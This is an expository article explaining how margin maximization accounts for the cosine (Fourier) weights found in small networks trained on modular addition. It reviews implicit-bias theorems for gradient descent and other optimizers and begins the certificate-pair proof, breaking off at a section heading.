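# Margin maximization as an explanation of Fourier features in networks trained on modular addition

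## Background: modular addition, cosine weights and margins

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus p, as hours do at 12. Small neural networks can learn it from examples, and researchers who inspect the trained weights find cosine waves that nobody built in. The weights into and out of each hidden neuron rise and fall over the numbers 0 to p − 1, usually at a single frequency per neuron. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proposes that these waves arise because training favours the network that scores the correct answer above the wrong ones by the widest margin for a given size of weights. For one simple kind of network, the paper derives this solution exactly and shows that it consists of cosine waves.

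### The task and the network

Throughout, p is an odd prime. When p = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 = 9 wraps round to 2. The 49 input pairs (a, b) and their answers make up the full table. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of seven entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's own position, so 5 becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Nothing in this encoding places 5 next to 6, or 6 next to 0, so any wave in the trained weights must have come from the answers and the training.

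The network has one layer of hidden neurons and no biases (constants added before or after the activation). Each neuron has three lists of p weights: u for the first number, v for the second and w for the output. Because the inputs are one-hot, the number a simply picks out the entry u(a), and b picks out v(b). The neuron adds the two, squares the sum, and contributes the square times w(c) to the score of each candidate answer c. Over all neurons:

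f(a, b)[c] = Σ (u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

This score is the logit of c, and the network's answer is the c with the highest logit. One neuron cannot do the task, so the right answer has to come from summing the neurons' outputs. Because a square is never negative, a single neuron always gives its highest score to the same c, the one where w peaks, whatever the inputs.

Most networks in practice use the ReLU activation, max(0, x), instead of the square. In *Where Do Features Come From?*, an informal account of the same research, Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023) describe starting with ReLU and getting weights that were periodic but slightly jagged. They suspected that ReLU caused the jaggedness. Switching to the square made the weights smooth and the algebra tractable.

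### One frequency is enough for the right answer

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of p numbers as a sum of waves. For a list g(0), …, g(p − 1), its coefficient at j is ĝ(j) = Σ g(x) · e^(−2πi·jx/p), summed over x. When the list is real, the coefficients at j and p − j are complex conjugates and describe one wave between them. What remains is a constant plus one cosine for each frequency k from 1 to (p − 1)/2:

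g(x) = constant + Σ A_k · cos(2πkx/p + φ_k)

The frequency k is the number of times the wave repeats over the numbers 0 to p − 1, the amplitude A_k is its height, and the phase φ_k is how far it is shifted sideways. With p = 7 there are three frequencies, so the description uses three amplitudes, three phases and a constant. That makes seven numbers, as many as in the original list, so any set of weights can be described this way. Trained neurons are unusual in that all but one of their amplitudes are close to zero. A one-hot list, by contrast, has the same amplitude at every frequency.

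Cosines suit modular addition because of a short identity. For any frequency k, the quantity cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) is largest when c is the correct answer. A cosine reaches 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, a + b − c must itself be a multiple of p. For 5 + 4 with p = 7 and k = 1, the scores are:

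| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(9 − c)/7) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

At k = 1, the correct answer, 2, scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours, 1 and 3. The calculation is like turning the hand of a seven-hour clock by five sevenths of a circle, then by four sevenths, so that it points to 2. At k = 2, each step is two sevenths of a turn. The numbers then sit around the face in a different order, but each still has its own place, so frequency 2 also gives the right answer. The closest wrong answers are now 5 and 6, which each score 0.62.

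With a larger modulus, a single frequency gives the correct answer only a very small lead. At p = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, whichever frequency is used. Adding several frequencies widens this gap because they all peak at the correct answer, while their next-highest scores fall on different wrong answers.

### Waves in trained networks

Researchers found the waves while studying grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples jumps suddenly, long after it has fitted its training examples perfectly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in language models, on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. It fitted those pairs quickly but generalized to the rest only after around 10,000 passes through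 the data. They then worked out how the trained network computes its answer. The first layer turns a and b into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in their main network). The middle layers use the trigonometric addition formulas to combine these into sines and cosines of the angle for a + b. The output layer forms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for each of the five frequencies k and adds them up.

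A weighted sum of those five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the neuron's variance. The deletion tests are stronger evidence, because a good fit could still be a coincidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss (the error that training minimizes) much worse, and removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 percent.

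Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found the same features in a far simpler network, the squared one defined above, and wrote down weights that solve the task. Each neuron has one frequency k, with

u(a) = cos(2πka/p + φ_u), v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + φ_v), w(c) = cos(2πkc/p + φ_w).

Squaring u(a) + v(b) produces the cross term 2u(a)v(b). A product of two cosines is a sum of two others, so this term includes a cosine that depends on a + b. Multiplying by w(c) applies the same rule again and brings in c. The result contains the useful wave, ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ_u + φ_v − φ_w), and eight others unrelated to the answer. If φ_u + φ_v = φ_w, the useful wave has no phase shift and peaks exactly at the correct c. The other eight keep a phase shift, so they roughly cancel when summed over many neurons whose phases are otherwise random, while the useful waves add up.

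Gromov then trained such networks and compared them with the formula. Plain gradient descent and AdamW, an optimizer with weight decay, both produced weights close to the formula's, with φ_u + φ_v − φ_w clustered tightly around zero. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula did, because training can tune the phases, which the formula draws at random.

The two studies disagree about what drives the change. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking only with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, or another form of regularization, and they observed that the wave solution needs smaller weights than a memorized one. Gromov got grokking with no regularization at all. The results can both be correct, since he used a different architecture and a squared-error loss, but grokking evidently doesn't always require an explicit penalty on weights.

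The waves also form when no pairs are held back from training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on the full table for p = 23. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together they covered all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for networks trained on all pairs, with the neurons spread almost evenly over the frequencies. A full table leaves no unseen pairs, so the waves cannot come from a need to generalize.

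### A solution without waves

Perhaps a squared network simply has no other way to add. Morwani and colleagues answered this with a construction that amounts to a lookup table. It assigns two neurons to each input pair. For the pair (5, 4), whose answer is 2, the first neuron has u equal to 1 at position 5, v equal to 1 at position 4, w equal to ¼ at position 2, and zeros everywhere else. The second neuron has the same u, but the signs of v and w are reversed. Both neurons can affect only the logit of c = 2, and on the 49 possible inputs they do so as follows:

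| Input | How many | First neuron | Second neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5, b = 4 | 1 | ¼ · (1 + 1)² = 1 | −¼ · (1 − 1)² = 0 | 1 |
| a = 5, b something else | 6 | ¼ · (1 + 0)² = ¼ | −¼ · (1 − 0)² = −¼ | 0 |
| a something else, b = 4 | 6 | ¼ · (0 + 1)² = ¼ | −¼ · (0 − 1)² = −¼ | 0 |
| neither matches | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron alone would also respond when only one of the two numbers matched, and the second exactly cancels that response. This follows from the identity (s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4st. When s and t are each 0 or 1, st is 1 only if both numbers match.

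Repeating this for all 49 pairs gives a network of 98 neurons (2p² in general) that assigns a logit of 1 to the correct answer and 0 to every other candidate. The construction does not use the fact that the task is addition, and it would store a table of random answers equally well. Each weight list is one-hot up to sign and scale, so its Fourier amplitudes are the same at every frequency.

At p = 71, a modulus that Morwani and colleagues used in experiments, the construction needs 10,082 neurons, while their trained networks had 500. It therefore shows that a wide network can solve the task without cosines, but not whether a narrow one can. Even for cosine networks, the task leaves much of the choice of frequencies and phases open. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a proof that a ReLU network solves modular addition at any prescribed nonzero frequencies, with probability approaching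 1 as the width grows, if the phases obey Gromov's condition and are otherwise random.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that gradient descent does not always pull a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table towards a wave. In the counterexample, the neuron starts out active on only one input pair, with a lower output weight on the correct answer than on the rest. Training reduces its activation to zero, after which its weights stop changing. The frozen weights are one-hot plus a constant, so every frequency holds the same share of their energy, 2/(p − 1), or a third each at p = 7. Random Gaussian starting weights have a positive probability of landing in a region where such failures occur. The result has little bearing on what wide networks do, because a single neuron cannot learn the table. It does mean that an explanation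 of the waves has to consider the whole network or conditions on how training starts.

### Margin and weight size

Both the lookup table and the cosine network get every pair right, so accuracy does not distinguish them. The margin is a finer measure. An example's margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest wrong logit, and a network's margin is the smallest of these differences over all examples. A network's margin is positive exactly when it gets every example right.

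By this measure the lookup network has a margin of 1, and the single cosine at k = 1 and p = 7 has a margin of 0.38. These margins can't be used to rank the two networks, because they depend on the size of the weights. Doubling all the lookup network's weights doubles u(a) + v(b), which quadruples its square, and multiplying by the doubled w makes the output eight times as large. The margin rises to 8, but the network's answers stay the same. Any network that classifies every input correctly can be scaled to have any positive margin, so maximizing the margin is only meaningful when the size of the weights is fixed.

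A network is homogeneous of degree ν if multiplying all its weights by any λ > 0 multiplies its output by λ^ν. The squared network has degree 3. Lyu and Li (2019) note in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that a ReLU network without biases has a degree equal to its number of layers. They divide the margin by the norm of the weights (a measure of their overall size) raised to the power ν. The result is the normalized margin, which equals the margin after rescaling the weights to norm 1. Doubling the squared network's weights multiplies both the margin and the divisor by 8, so the normalized margin stays the same. For homogeneous networks, maximizing the normalized margin gives the same solutions, up to scale, as fixing the margin at 1 and minimizing the norm.

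This still leaves a choice of norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and ordinary weight decay penalizes its square. Morwani and colleagues instead prove their theorem for the L2,3 norm, which is the cube root of a sum over all neurons, where each neuron contributes the cube of the L2 norm of its weights (u, v and w together). Practitioners rarely train with this penalty, and He and colleagues call it non-standard. Edelman and colleagues call it the natural norm for squared activations.

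The L2,3 norm is natural for a network with squared activations because, unlike the L2 norm, it does not penalize spreading a computation over several neurons. For example, a neuron of norm 1 can be replaced by two identical copies, each scaled by 0.79, the cube root of one half. Each copy produces half of the original output, so the network computes the same function. The L2,3 norm is still 1, because each copy contributes one half to the sum of cubes, but the L2 norm rises from 1 to 1.12. For two-layer ReLU networks, which are homogeneous of degree 2, the L2 norm is the one that stays the same when a neuron is split this way.

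Under the L2,3 norm, the lookup table has a smaller normalized margin than the best cosine network. This would explain the cosine weights if training led to large normalized margins. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved a link of this kind in *Regularization Matters* for homogeneous networks trained with a very weak penalty on their weights. Is that link strong enough to explain why training produces cosine weights rather than a lookup table?

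## Establish that training leads to a maximum-margin solution

The strongest results linking training to margin maximization assume that the network exactly minimizes its loss with a penalty on the weights. As the penalty becomes very weak, the normalized margin approaches its maximum in whatever norm the penalty uses, including the L2,3 norm. Theorems about gradient descent do not assume an exact minimum, but they reach a weaker conclusion, which concerns the L2 norm. All these results concern the margin on the training examples. Morwani and colleagues derive their exact solution for the full addition table, so the theorems apply to it directly only when training uses all p² pairs.

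### Why the smallest margin comes to dominate

The theorems rest on how cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, behaves once a network gets every training example right. If the correct answer leads wrong answer c by m_c logits, the loss on that example is

log(1 + Σ exp(−m_c)), summed over the wrong answers.

The loss falls towards zero as the leads grow but never reaches it, so training can always lower it further by enlarging the weights.

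Larger weights also concentrate the remaining loss on the examples with the smallest margins. Suppose two examples, each with a single wrong answer, have margins of 2 and 3. The loss on the first is 2.6 times the loss on the second. Doubling the weights of the squared network multiplies both margins by 8, to 16 and 24, and the ratio of the losses rises to about 3,000.

Soudry and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem in 2018 for logistic regression, in which a linear classifier multiplies the input by a weight vector and answers according to the sign of the result. As Lyu and Li recount, Soudry and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent without any penalty on the weights turns the weight vector towards the direction with the largest L2 margin. The norm of the weights grows like the logarithm of training time, and the loss falls like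 the inverse of training time. Minimizing the loss with an L2 penalty gives the same direction in the limit where the penalty shrinks to zero.

A linear classifier on one-hot inputs cannot solve modular addition. Its logit for c is the sum of a term that depends on a and c and a term that depends on b and c. For a fixed a, the answer a + b takes every value once as b runs from 0 to p − 1, so the first term has the same average over the correct answers as over all candidates. The same holds for the second term when b is fixed. Over all pairs, the correct logit is therefore no higher on average than the others, so it cannot be the highest for every pair. The task needs a nonlinear network, for which the theorems with and without a penalty give different guarantees.

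### With a vanishing penalty

Wei and colleagues consider weights that minimize the average cross-entropy plus a penalty ε‖θ‖^r, where θ stands for all the weights, ε sets the strength of the penalty, r is any fixed positive power and ‖·‖ is any norm. They prove that the normalized margin of the global minimizer tends to the maximum as ε goes to zero, provided that the network is homogeneous and continuous in its weights and that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly.

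Let R be the norm of the minimizing weights, γ their normalized margin, and γ* the largest normalized margin that any weights achieve. For a network of degree ν, the minimizer's actual margin is R^ν · γ.

R must grow without limit as ε shrinks. Scaling up a network that classifies every example correctly brings its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, and a small enough ε makes the penalty on that network's weights negligible. The minimum of the objective therefore tends to zero as ε does, which is impossible if the weights stay bounded.

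Now rescale the maximum-margin network to the same norm R. Both networks incur the same penalty, so the minimizer's cross-entropy cannot be the higher of the two. The full table has p² pairs with p − 1 wrong answers each. For large R, the minimizer's worst pair alone contributes about exp(−R^ν γ)/p² to its average loss, while the rescaled network's average loss is at most (p − 1) · exp(−R^ν γ*). Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives, approximately,

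γ* − γ ≤ log(p²(p − 1)) / R^ν.

The numerator is fixed and R grows, so the gap shrinks to zero. The proof uses only one property of the norm, that two networks of equal norm incur equal penalties, so the theorem holds for L2,3 as well as for L2. Because the margin is a continuous function of the weights, the rescaled weights must also approach the set of maximum-margin networks.

The bound may guarantee a near-maximum margin only when the weights are very large. At p = 71 the numerator is 12.8, so guaranteeing 90 percent of the maximum margin requires weights large enough that the best network of that size would put the correct answer about 128 logits ahead of the closest wrong answers on every pair. Each of those wrong answers would then have a probability below 10^−55. Training may well come close to the maximum margin with smaller weights, but the bound does not guarantee it.

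Wei and colleagues also prove a bound for training that does not fully minimize the objective. If ε is small enough and training brings the objective within a factor α of its minimum, with α at most 2, the normalized margin is at least γ*/(10 · α^(ν/r)). For the squared network with the cube of the L2,3 norm as the penalty, the exponent ν/r is 1, so a network whose objective is within a factor of 2 of the minimum has at least 5 percent of the maximum margin.

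For two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, the same authors prove a similar result about the norm rather than the margin. As the L2 penalty goes to zero, the norm of the minimizer approaches the smallest norm with which the network can fit its targets exactly. Gromov's experiments also use squared error, but not ReLU activations.

### Without a penalty

Lyu and Li analyze how the weights change during training instead of starting their analysis from a perfect minimum. They assume that the network is homogeneous, that the loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does, and that at some point in training the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. Their theorem for gradient descent also requires the output to be a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ReLU but allows the quadratic activation,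 which they give as an example. Their result for gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, also covers ReLU.

Once the loss has passed the threshold, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The reason has to do with two parts of the weights' motion. One part lies along the weights and makes them longer, and the other lies at right angles to them and turns them. Lyu and Li prove that under gradient flow the smoothed margin rises whenever the weights turn, and rises more the faster they turn. As the normalized margin has an upper limit, the weights cannot keep turning at a steady rate as they grow. When they have almost stopped turning, they point along the negative gradient of the loss, and that alignment yields the first-order conditions for the problem

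minimize ½‖θ‖² in the L2 norm, with every correct logit ahead of every wrong one by at least 1.

A point that meets those conditions is called a KKT point, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. By the theorem, any direction the weights approach, even if only from time to time, is the direction of a KKT point.

The argument does not rule out weights whose direction never converges, and Lyu and Li built a smooth homogeneous function for which gradient flow circles forever. According to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction converges if the network can be built from a broad class of well-behaved functions, which includes polynomials, exponentials and ReLU. The squared network is a polynomial in its weights, so it belongs to this class.

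Convergence is slow. For a network of degree ν, the norm of the weights grows like the 1/ν power of the logarithm of training time. With degree 3, doubling the norm means raising the training time to the eighth power, so weights that reach a given norm after 1,000 units of time would reach twice that norm after about 10^24 units. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits for 10,000 passes through the data. The normalized margin reached about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate, and about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

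An explicit penalty can make a visible difference on such timescales. Wei and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 200 synthetic examples from large random starting weights. Training error reached zero within 50 steps, but after 20,000 steps the networks without a penalty had smaller margins than those with one. Few neurons in the networks without a penalty had changed which examples they responded to.

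If training fits the addition table, the squared network meets Lyu and Li's conditions, so unpenalized gradient descent with small enough steps takes it towards KKT points of the L2 problem. The exact solution, however, is the global optimum of a problem with a different norm, L2,3, and a KKT point need not be a global optimum.

### KKT points that are not optimal

A small example shows how much the second difference matters. Suppose a classifier has two weights, x and y, and a single training example, on which its output is x³ + 2y³ and should be positive. Like the squared network, this classifier has degree 3. The margin problem is to minimize ½(x² + y²) subject to x³ + 2y³ ≥ 1.

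At a KKT point, the weights equal the gradient of the output times a multiplier μ that is zero or positive, and μ can be positive only if the output is exactly 1. (With several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the weights equal the sum of the gradients so multiplied.) Here the conditions are x = 3μx² and y = 6μy². They have three solutions:

| x | y | L2 norm | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|
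| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 |

Only the last is the optimum, but gradient flow can end at the direction (1, 0). The derivatives of x³ and 2y³ are 3x² and 6y², so each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which amplifies an early lead. Solving the equations shows that the direction converges to (1, 0) if x starts at more than twice y. From x = 1 and y = 0.4, for example, y levels off at 2 while x grows without bound. The example stays correctly classified throughout, and the normalized margin rises, as it must by Lyu and Li's theorem, but only to half the maximum.

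Every global optimum of the margin problem is a KKT point. The converse holds for linear classifiers, but Lyu and Li point out that it fails for deeper networks, where examples in which gradient descent does not reach the largest margin are easy to construct. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro studied the subject in *On margin maximization in linear and ReLU networks* (2022).

Modular addition also has KKT points of this kind, one of which is a lookup table. We can construct it from the 98-neuron table for p = 7 by subtracting 1/7 from every entry of each one-hot list, so that the list sums to zero, and giving u, v and w equal scale. At unit scale, the two neurons for the pair (5, 4) have weights of size 6/7 at positions 5, 4 and 2, and 1/7 everywhere else, and they differ only in the signs of v and w. The table still works, and on each of the 49 pairs the correct logit exceeds all six wrong ones by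 the same amount.

Since all the leads are equal, every constraint can have the same multiplier. The KKT conditions then require each neuron's weights to be proportional to the gradient of its contribution to the average lead, with the same factor for all neurons. When w sums to zero, that contribution is proportional to

Σ u(a) · v(b) · w(a + b), summed over all pairs.

The gradient with respect to u(a) is proportional to Σ_b v(b) · w(a + b). For the pair (5, 4), subtracting 1/7 from each entry of v does not change this sum, because the entries of w add up to zero, so the sum equals w(a + 4). This is 6/7 at a = 5 and −1/7 elsewhere, which matches u. The same calculation recovers v and w, and it also works for the partner neuron. The centred lookup table is therefore a KKT point of the L2 problem.

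For p = 7, a cosine network with 24 neurons, eight at each of the three frequencies, can have the same L2 norm as this network and 3.5 times its margin. For general p, the factor is p/2.

Gradient flow that starts exactly at the centred lookup table only scales up the weights, so the normalized margin never improves. With an L2 or L2,3 penalty, training stops at the scale where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel. Random initialization will not land exactly on this point, and the KKT conditions don't determine whether training that starts nearby would converge to it. But they do show that Lyu and Li's theorem alone cannot explain the Fourier features.

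The calculation also shows how much the theorem of Wei and colleagues depends on the assumption of a global minimum. If the objective is only nearly minimal, they guarantee a margin of at least 5 percent of the largest. At p = 71 the centred lookup table has 17 percent of the largest L2,3 margin, so this guarantee would not rule it out.

### Infinitely wide networks

For some networks, infinite width removes the bad stopping points. Chizat and Bach proved in 2020 that gradient flow maximizes a margin on infinitely wide two-layer networks whose neurons have degree 2. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) identifies the norm used in this margin as the variation norm. This norm measures a function instead of a list of weights, and is roughly the smallest total neuron weight that can produce the function.

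Wei and colleagues prove a related result for penalized training. They treat the infinitely wide network as a distribution over possible neurons, with the network's output as an average over that distribution. A convex loss is therefore also convex in the distribution, and there is always some way to improve a distribution that is not optimal. Their algorithm adds a little uniform noise at each step, in effect restarting a tiny fraction of the neurons, so that there are always some from which an improvement can grow. The algorithm comes within any chosen distance of the global minimum in polynomial time.

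This theorem would supply the missing assumption, but it doesn't apply to the squared network. It requires both the neurons and the penalty to have degree 2, while a squared neuron and the cube of the L2,3 norm both have degree 3. The L2,3 proof works because those two degrees are equal. The theorem also doesn't cover finite networks with a few hundred neurons.

### Other optimizers maximize other margins

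Few practitioners use plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient, and Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts the step for each weight matrix as a whole. Gronich and Vardi show that the choice of optimizer changes the norm in which the margin grows.

The argument starts from steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given length. Which step that is depends on the norm used to measure length. The L2 norm gives ordinary gradient descent. The L∞ norm, the size of the largest entry, gives a method that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. For homogeneous networks, steepest descent in any norm leads towards KKT points of the margin-maximization problem in that norm.

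Momentum complicates this because the optimizer follows a running average of past gradients. But if the learning rate falls quickly enough, the gradient changes so slowly that the average stays close to the current gradient. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. For weights with substantial gradients, this ratio approaches plus or minus 1, so Adam approximates the sign method and has the same L∞ norm. Muon's norm is the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

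The theorems have conditions that typical experiments on modular addition do not meet. They cover binary classification, while modular addition has p possible answers. They assume that the weights converge in direction to a network with a positive margin. For a network of degree 3, the learning rate must fall faster than t^(−2/3), where t is time, but not so fast that training stalls. The analysis of Adam also omits the small constant that implementations add to the denominator for stability.

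Gronich and Vardi tested the predictions on two-layer networks that classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even. With squared ReLU, which makes the network homogeneous of degree 3, normalized gradient descent ended with the largest L2 margin, Adam and Signum (the sign method with momentum) with the largest L∞ margins, and Muon with the largest spectral margin. The ordering was the same for plain ReLU, which their main theorems do not cover.

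For modular addition, the change of norm could affect the shape of the weights. Converting a neuron's weights to Fourier coefficients preserves their L2 norm up to a constant factor, but not their L∞ norm. A neuron's contribution to the average lead is linear in each weight when the others are held fixed, so if the only limit is on the largest weight, some neuron with every weight at plus or minus that limit does at least as well as any other. That neuron's weights would jump between two values instead of following a smooth cosine. The average lead isn't the margin, so this does not determine the best L∞ network, but it is a reason not to assume that the cosine solution carries over to Adam. Muon's spectral norm is closer to L2 in this respect, because the conversion preserves it up to a constant factor.

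However, Gromov obtained nearly cosine weights with AdamW, whose weight decay is not equivalent to an L2 penalty. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that the limit points of AdamW are KKT points of the loss under a bound on the L∞ norm. Gromov used squared error and a finite amount of training, so his result does not contradict the theorems for cross-entropy. But it suggests that cosines can form for reasons that the optimizer's limiting norm does not explain.

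In principle, steepest descent in the L2,3 norm would remove the mismatch of norms without a regularization penalty, but the guarantee would still extend only to KKT points.

### Networks that are not quite homogeneous

Many networks have parts that break homogeneity, such as biases and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Cai and colleagues extend the unpenalized results to networks that are almost homogeneous when the weights are large. For example, if an output bias is added to the squared network, multiplying every parameter by 10 multiplies the original output by 1,000 but the bias by only 10. The bias therefore matters less as the weights grow, and in the limit the margin problem is the same as for the network without the bias.

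Training must first bring the loss below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity. After that, the normalized margin rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges. If the network is also smooth enough, the limiting direction is a KKT point of the L2 margin-maximization problem for the network's homogeneous part. The proofs cover only binary classification with an exponential loss.

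The theorem does not cover softmax attention or normalization layers, because their outputs stay bounded however large their weights become. A standard transformer, the kind of network in which Nanda and colleagues found cosine waves, therefore has no such guarantee. The table lists what each procedure is known to achieve.

| Training procedure | Norm | Strongest guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
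| Gradient descent on a linear classifier | L2 | Largest margin | Soudry and colleagues |
| Global minimization with a vanishing penalty | Any, including L2,3 | Largest margin, if training finds the global minimum | Wei and colleagues |
| Gradient descent on a smooth homogeneous network, no penalty | L2 | KKT point | Lyu and Li |
| Gradient flow on an infinitely wide two-layer network of degree 2 | Variation norm | Largest margin | Chizat and Bach |
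| Gradient descent on a smooth, nearly homogeneous network | L2, for the homogeneous part | KKT point; two answers only | Cai and colleagues |
| Gradient descent with momentum | L2 | KKT point if the direction converges; two answers only | Gronich and Vardi |
| Adam or Signum | L∞ | KKT point if the direction converges; two answers only | Gronich and Vardi |
| Muon | Largest spectral norm | KKT point if the direction converges; two answers only | Gronich and Vardi |
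| AdamW | L∞ | KKT point of the loss under a bound on the norm; no margin guarantee | Xie and Li |

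## Find the neurons that add most to the margin

Morwani and colleagues prove a theorem about squared networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which means 24 for p = 7 and 280 for p = 71. If such a network has the largest possible L2,3 margin on the full table, every neuron has the form that Gromov wrote down by hand: three cosines with the same height and frequency, whose phases satisfy φ_u + φ_v = φ_w. They derive this form from maximizing the margin, without assuming that the weights are waves.

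Morwani and colleagues look for the kind of neuron that individually adds most to the correct answer's lead, averaged over the addition table, and then show that a maximum-margin network contains only neurons of that kind. The proof therefore does not require a search through whole networks.

### The margin as a game between two players

The margin is the correct answer's smallest lead on any input pair. Imagine that one player chooses a network with L2,3 norm at most 1 and wants the leads to be large. A second player sees the network, chooses a probability distribution over the p² pairs, and wants the average lead under that distribution to be small. The second player can do no better than put all the probability on the pair with the smallest lead, so the average equals the margin. The largest possible margin is therefore

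γ* = max over networks θ, min over distributions q, of the average lead of θ under q.

If the second player moves first instead, the first player can tailor the network to the distribution, so the result is at least as high as before. Therefore, for any fixed distribution q, no network's margin can exceed the best average lead under q. This is the max-min inequality, which Edelman and colleagues describe as the central tool of the proof.

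Some distributions give a much lower ceiling than others. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, with |x| + |y| ≤ 1, and its leads on two examples are x and y. If the first example has probability 0.9, the best average lead is 0.9, at x = 1 and y = 0. That ceiling is correct but far too high. If both examples have probability 0.5, the ceiling drops to 0.5. The network with x = y = 0.5 has that margin, so no network can have a larger one.

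Morwani and colleagues call such a combination a certificate pair. It consists of a network θ* and a distribution q*, each of which is a best reply to the other:

- No network of norm at most 1 has a larger average lead under q* than θ* has. This makes the average lead of θ* a ceiling on every margin.
- No distribution gives θ* a smaller average lead than q* does. This makes the average lead of θ* equal to its margin.

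Together, the two conditions imply that θ* reaches the ceiling. The first alone is not enough. In the small example, the network with x = 1 and y = 0 also has an average lead of 0.5 when the examples are equally likely, but its margin is 0.

A neural network may not have a certificate pair, so the method starts by guessing q*. For the addition table, the obvious guess is the uniform distribution. Adding 1 to every a and to every answer leaves the table unchanged, so no input pair is harder than any other. If the certificate pair can be completed, it proves the guess correct.

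### Why the best wrong answer gets in the way

With the uniform distribution fixed, the next step is to find the network with the largest average lead. This would be much easier if each neuron had its own score and the network's score were their sum. The correct logit is already a sum over neurons, but the highest wrong logit can't be scored one neuron at a time because which wrong answer has the highest logit depends on all the neurons together.

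For example, with cosine scores and p = 7, the correct answer leads by 0.38 at both frequency 1 and frequency 2. Adding the two cosines gives a lead of 1.60, more than double the sum of the separate leads, because the two cosines have different runners-up.

The remedy is to replace the highest wrong logit with a weighted average of the wrong logits, using non-negative weights that are chosen in advance and add up to 1. The correct logit minus this average is the class-weighted margin. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) compare this to label smoothing, a training technique that assigns a little of the target probability to wrong answers. For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues give each of the p − 1 wrong answers the same weight.

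Class-weighted margins add up. In the example, each cosine has a class-weighted margin of 1.17, and their sum has one of 2.33. The class-weighted margin can be much larger than the true margin, which is 1.60 here. It is never smaller, because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers it averages.

The two margins agree when every wrong answer that has a positive weight is tied for the highest wrong logit. Morwani and colleagues label this condition C.1 and require it on every pair to which q* gives positive probability. With equal weights and a uniform q*, all the wrong answers must have the same logit on every pair in the table. The sum of two cosines doesn't meet this condition, because its wrong logits range from −1.12 to 0.40.

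Suppose that some network θ* has the largest average class-weighted margin of all networks with norm at most 1. Suppose also that it satisfies C.1 and has the same lead on every pair. Then for any other network θ of norm at most 1,

margin of θ ≤ average lead of θ ≤ average class-weighted margin of θ ≤ average class-weighted margin of θ* = margin of θ*.

So θ* has the largest possible margin. If another network θ has the same margin, the chain of inequalities for θ starts and ends with the same number, so every step must be an equality. In particular, θ must also maximize the average class-weighted margin. Anything true of all maximizers of the average class-weighted margin is therefore true of all maximum-margin networks, and one θ* is enough to prove this.

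### From the network to a single neuron

Each neuron in the squared network has degree 3 in its weights, so a neuron of norm r contributes r³ times as much as it would if its weights were rescaled to norm 1. The L2,3 norm constraint limits the sum of these cubes to 1. When the sum equals 1, the network's average class-weighted margin is a weighted average of its neurons' scores at norm 1, with the cubes as weights.

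A weighted average reaches the highest possible score only if every item with a positive weight has that score. So in a network with the largest average class-weighted margin, every neuron is a scaled copy of a best neuron. The allowance can be divided among the best neurons in any way, which leaves plenty of freedom to create the ties that C.1 requires.

Morwani and colleagues say they chose their norm because it allows that freedom. The L2 norm instead limits the sum of squares, so the sum of cubes is largest when one neuron has all the weight. Ten equal neurons, for example, would each have norm 0.32, and their cubes would add up to only 0.32, compared with 1 for a single neuron. The best reply to the uniform distribution would then be a network with a single active neuron, which cannot solve the task or make all the wrong answers tie. The proof therefore does not carry over to ordinary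 weight decay.

### One neuron in Fourier terms

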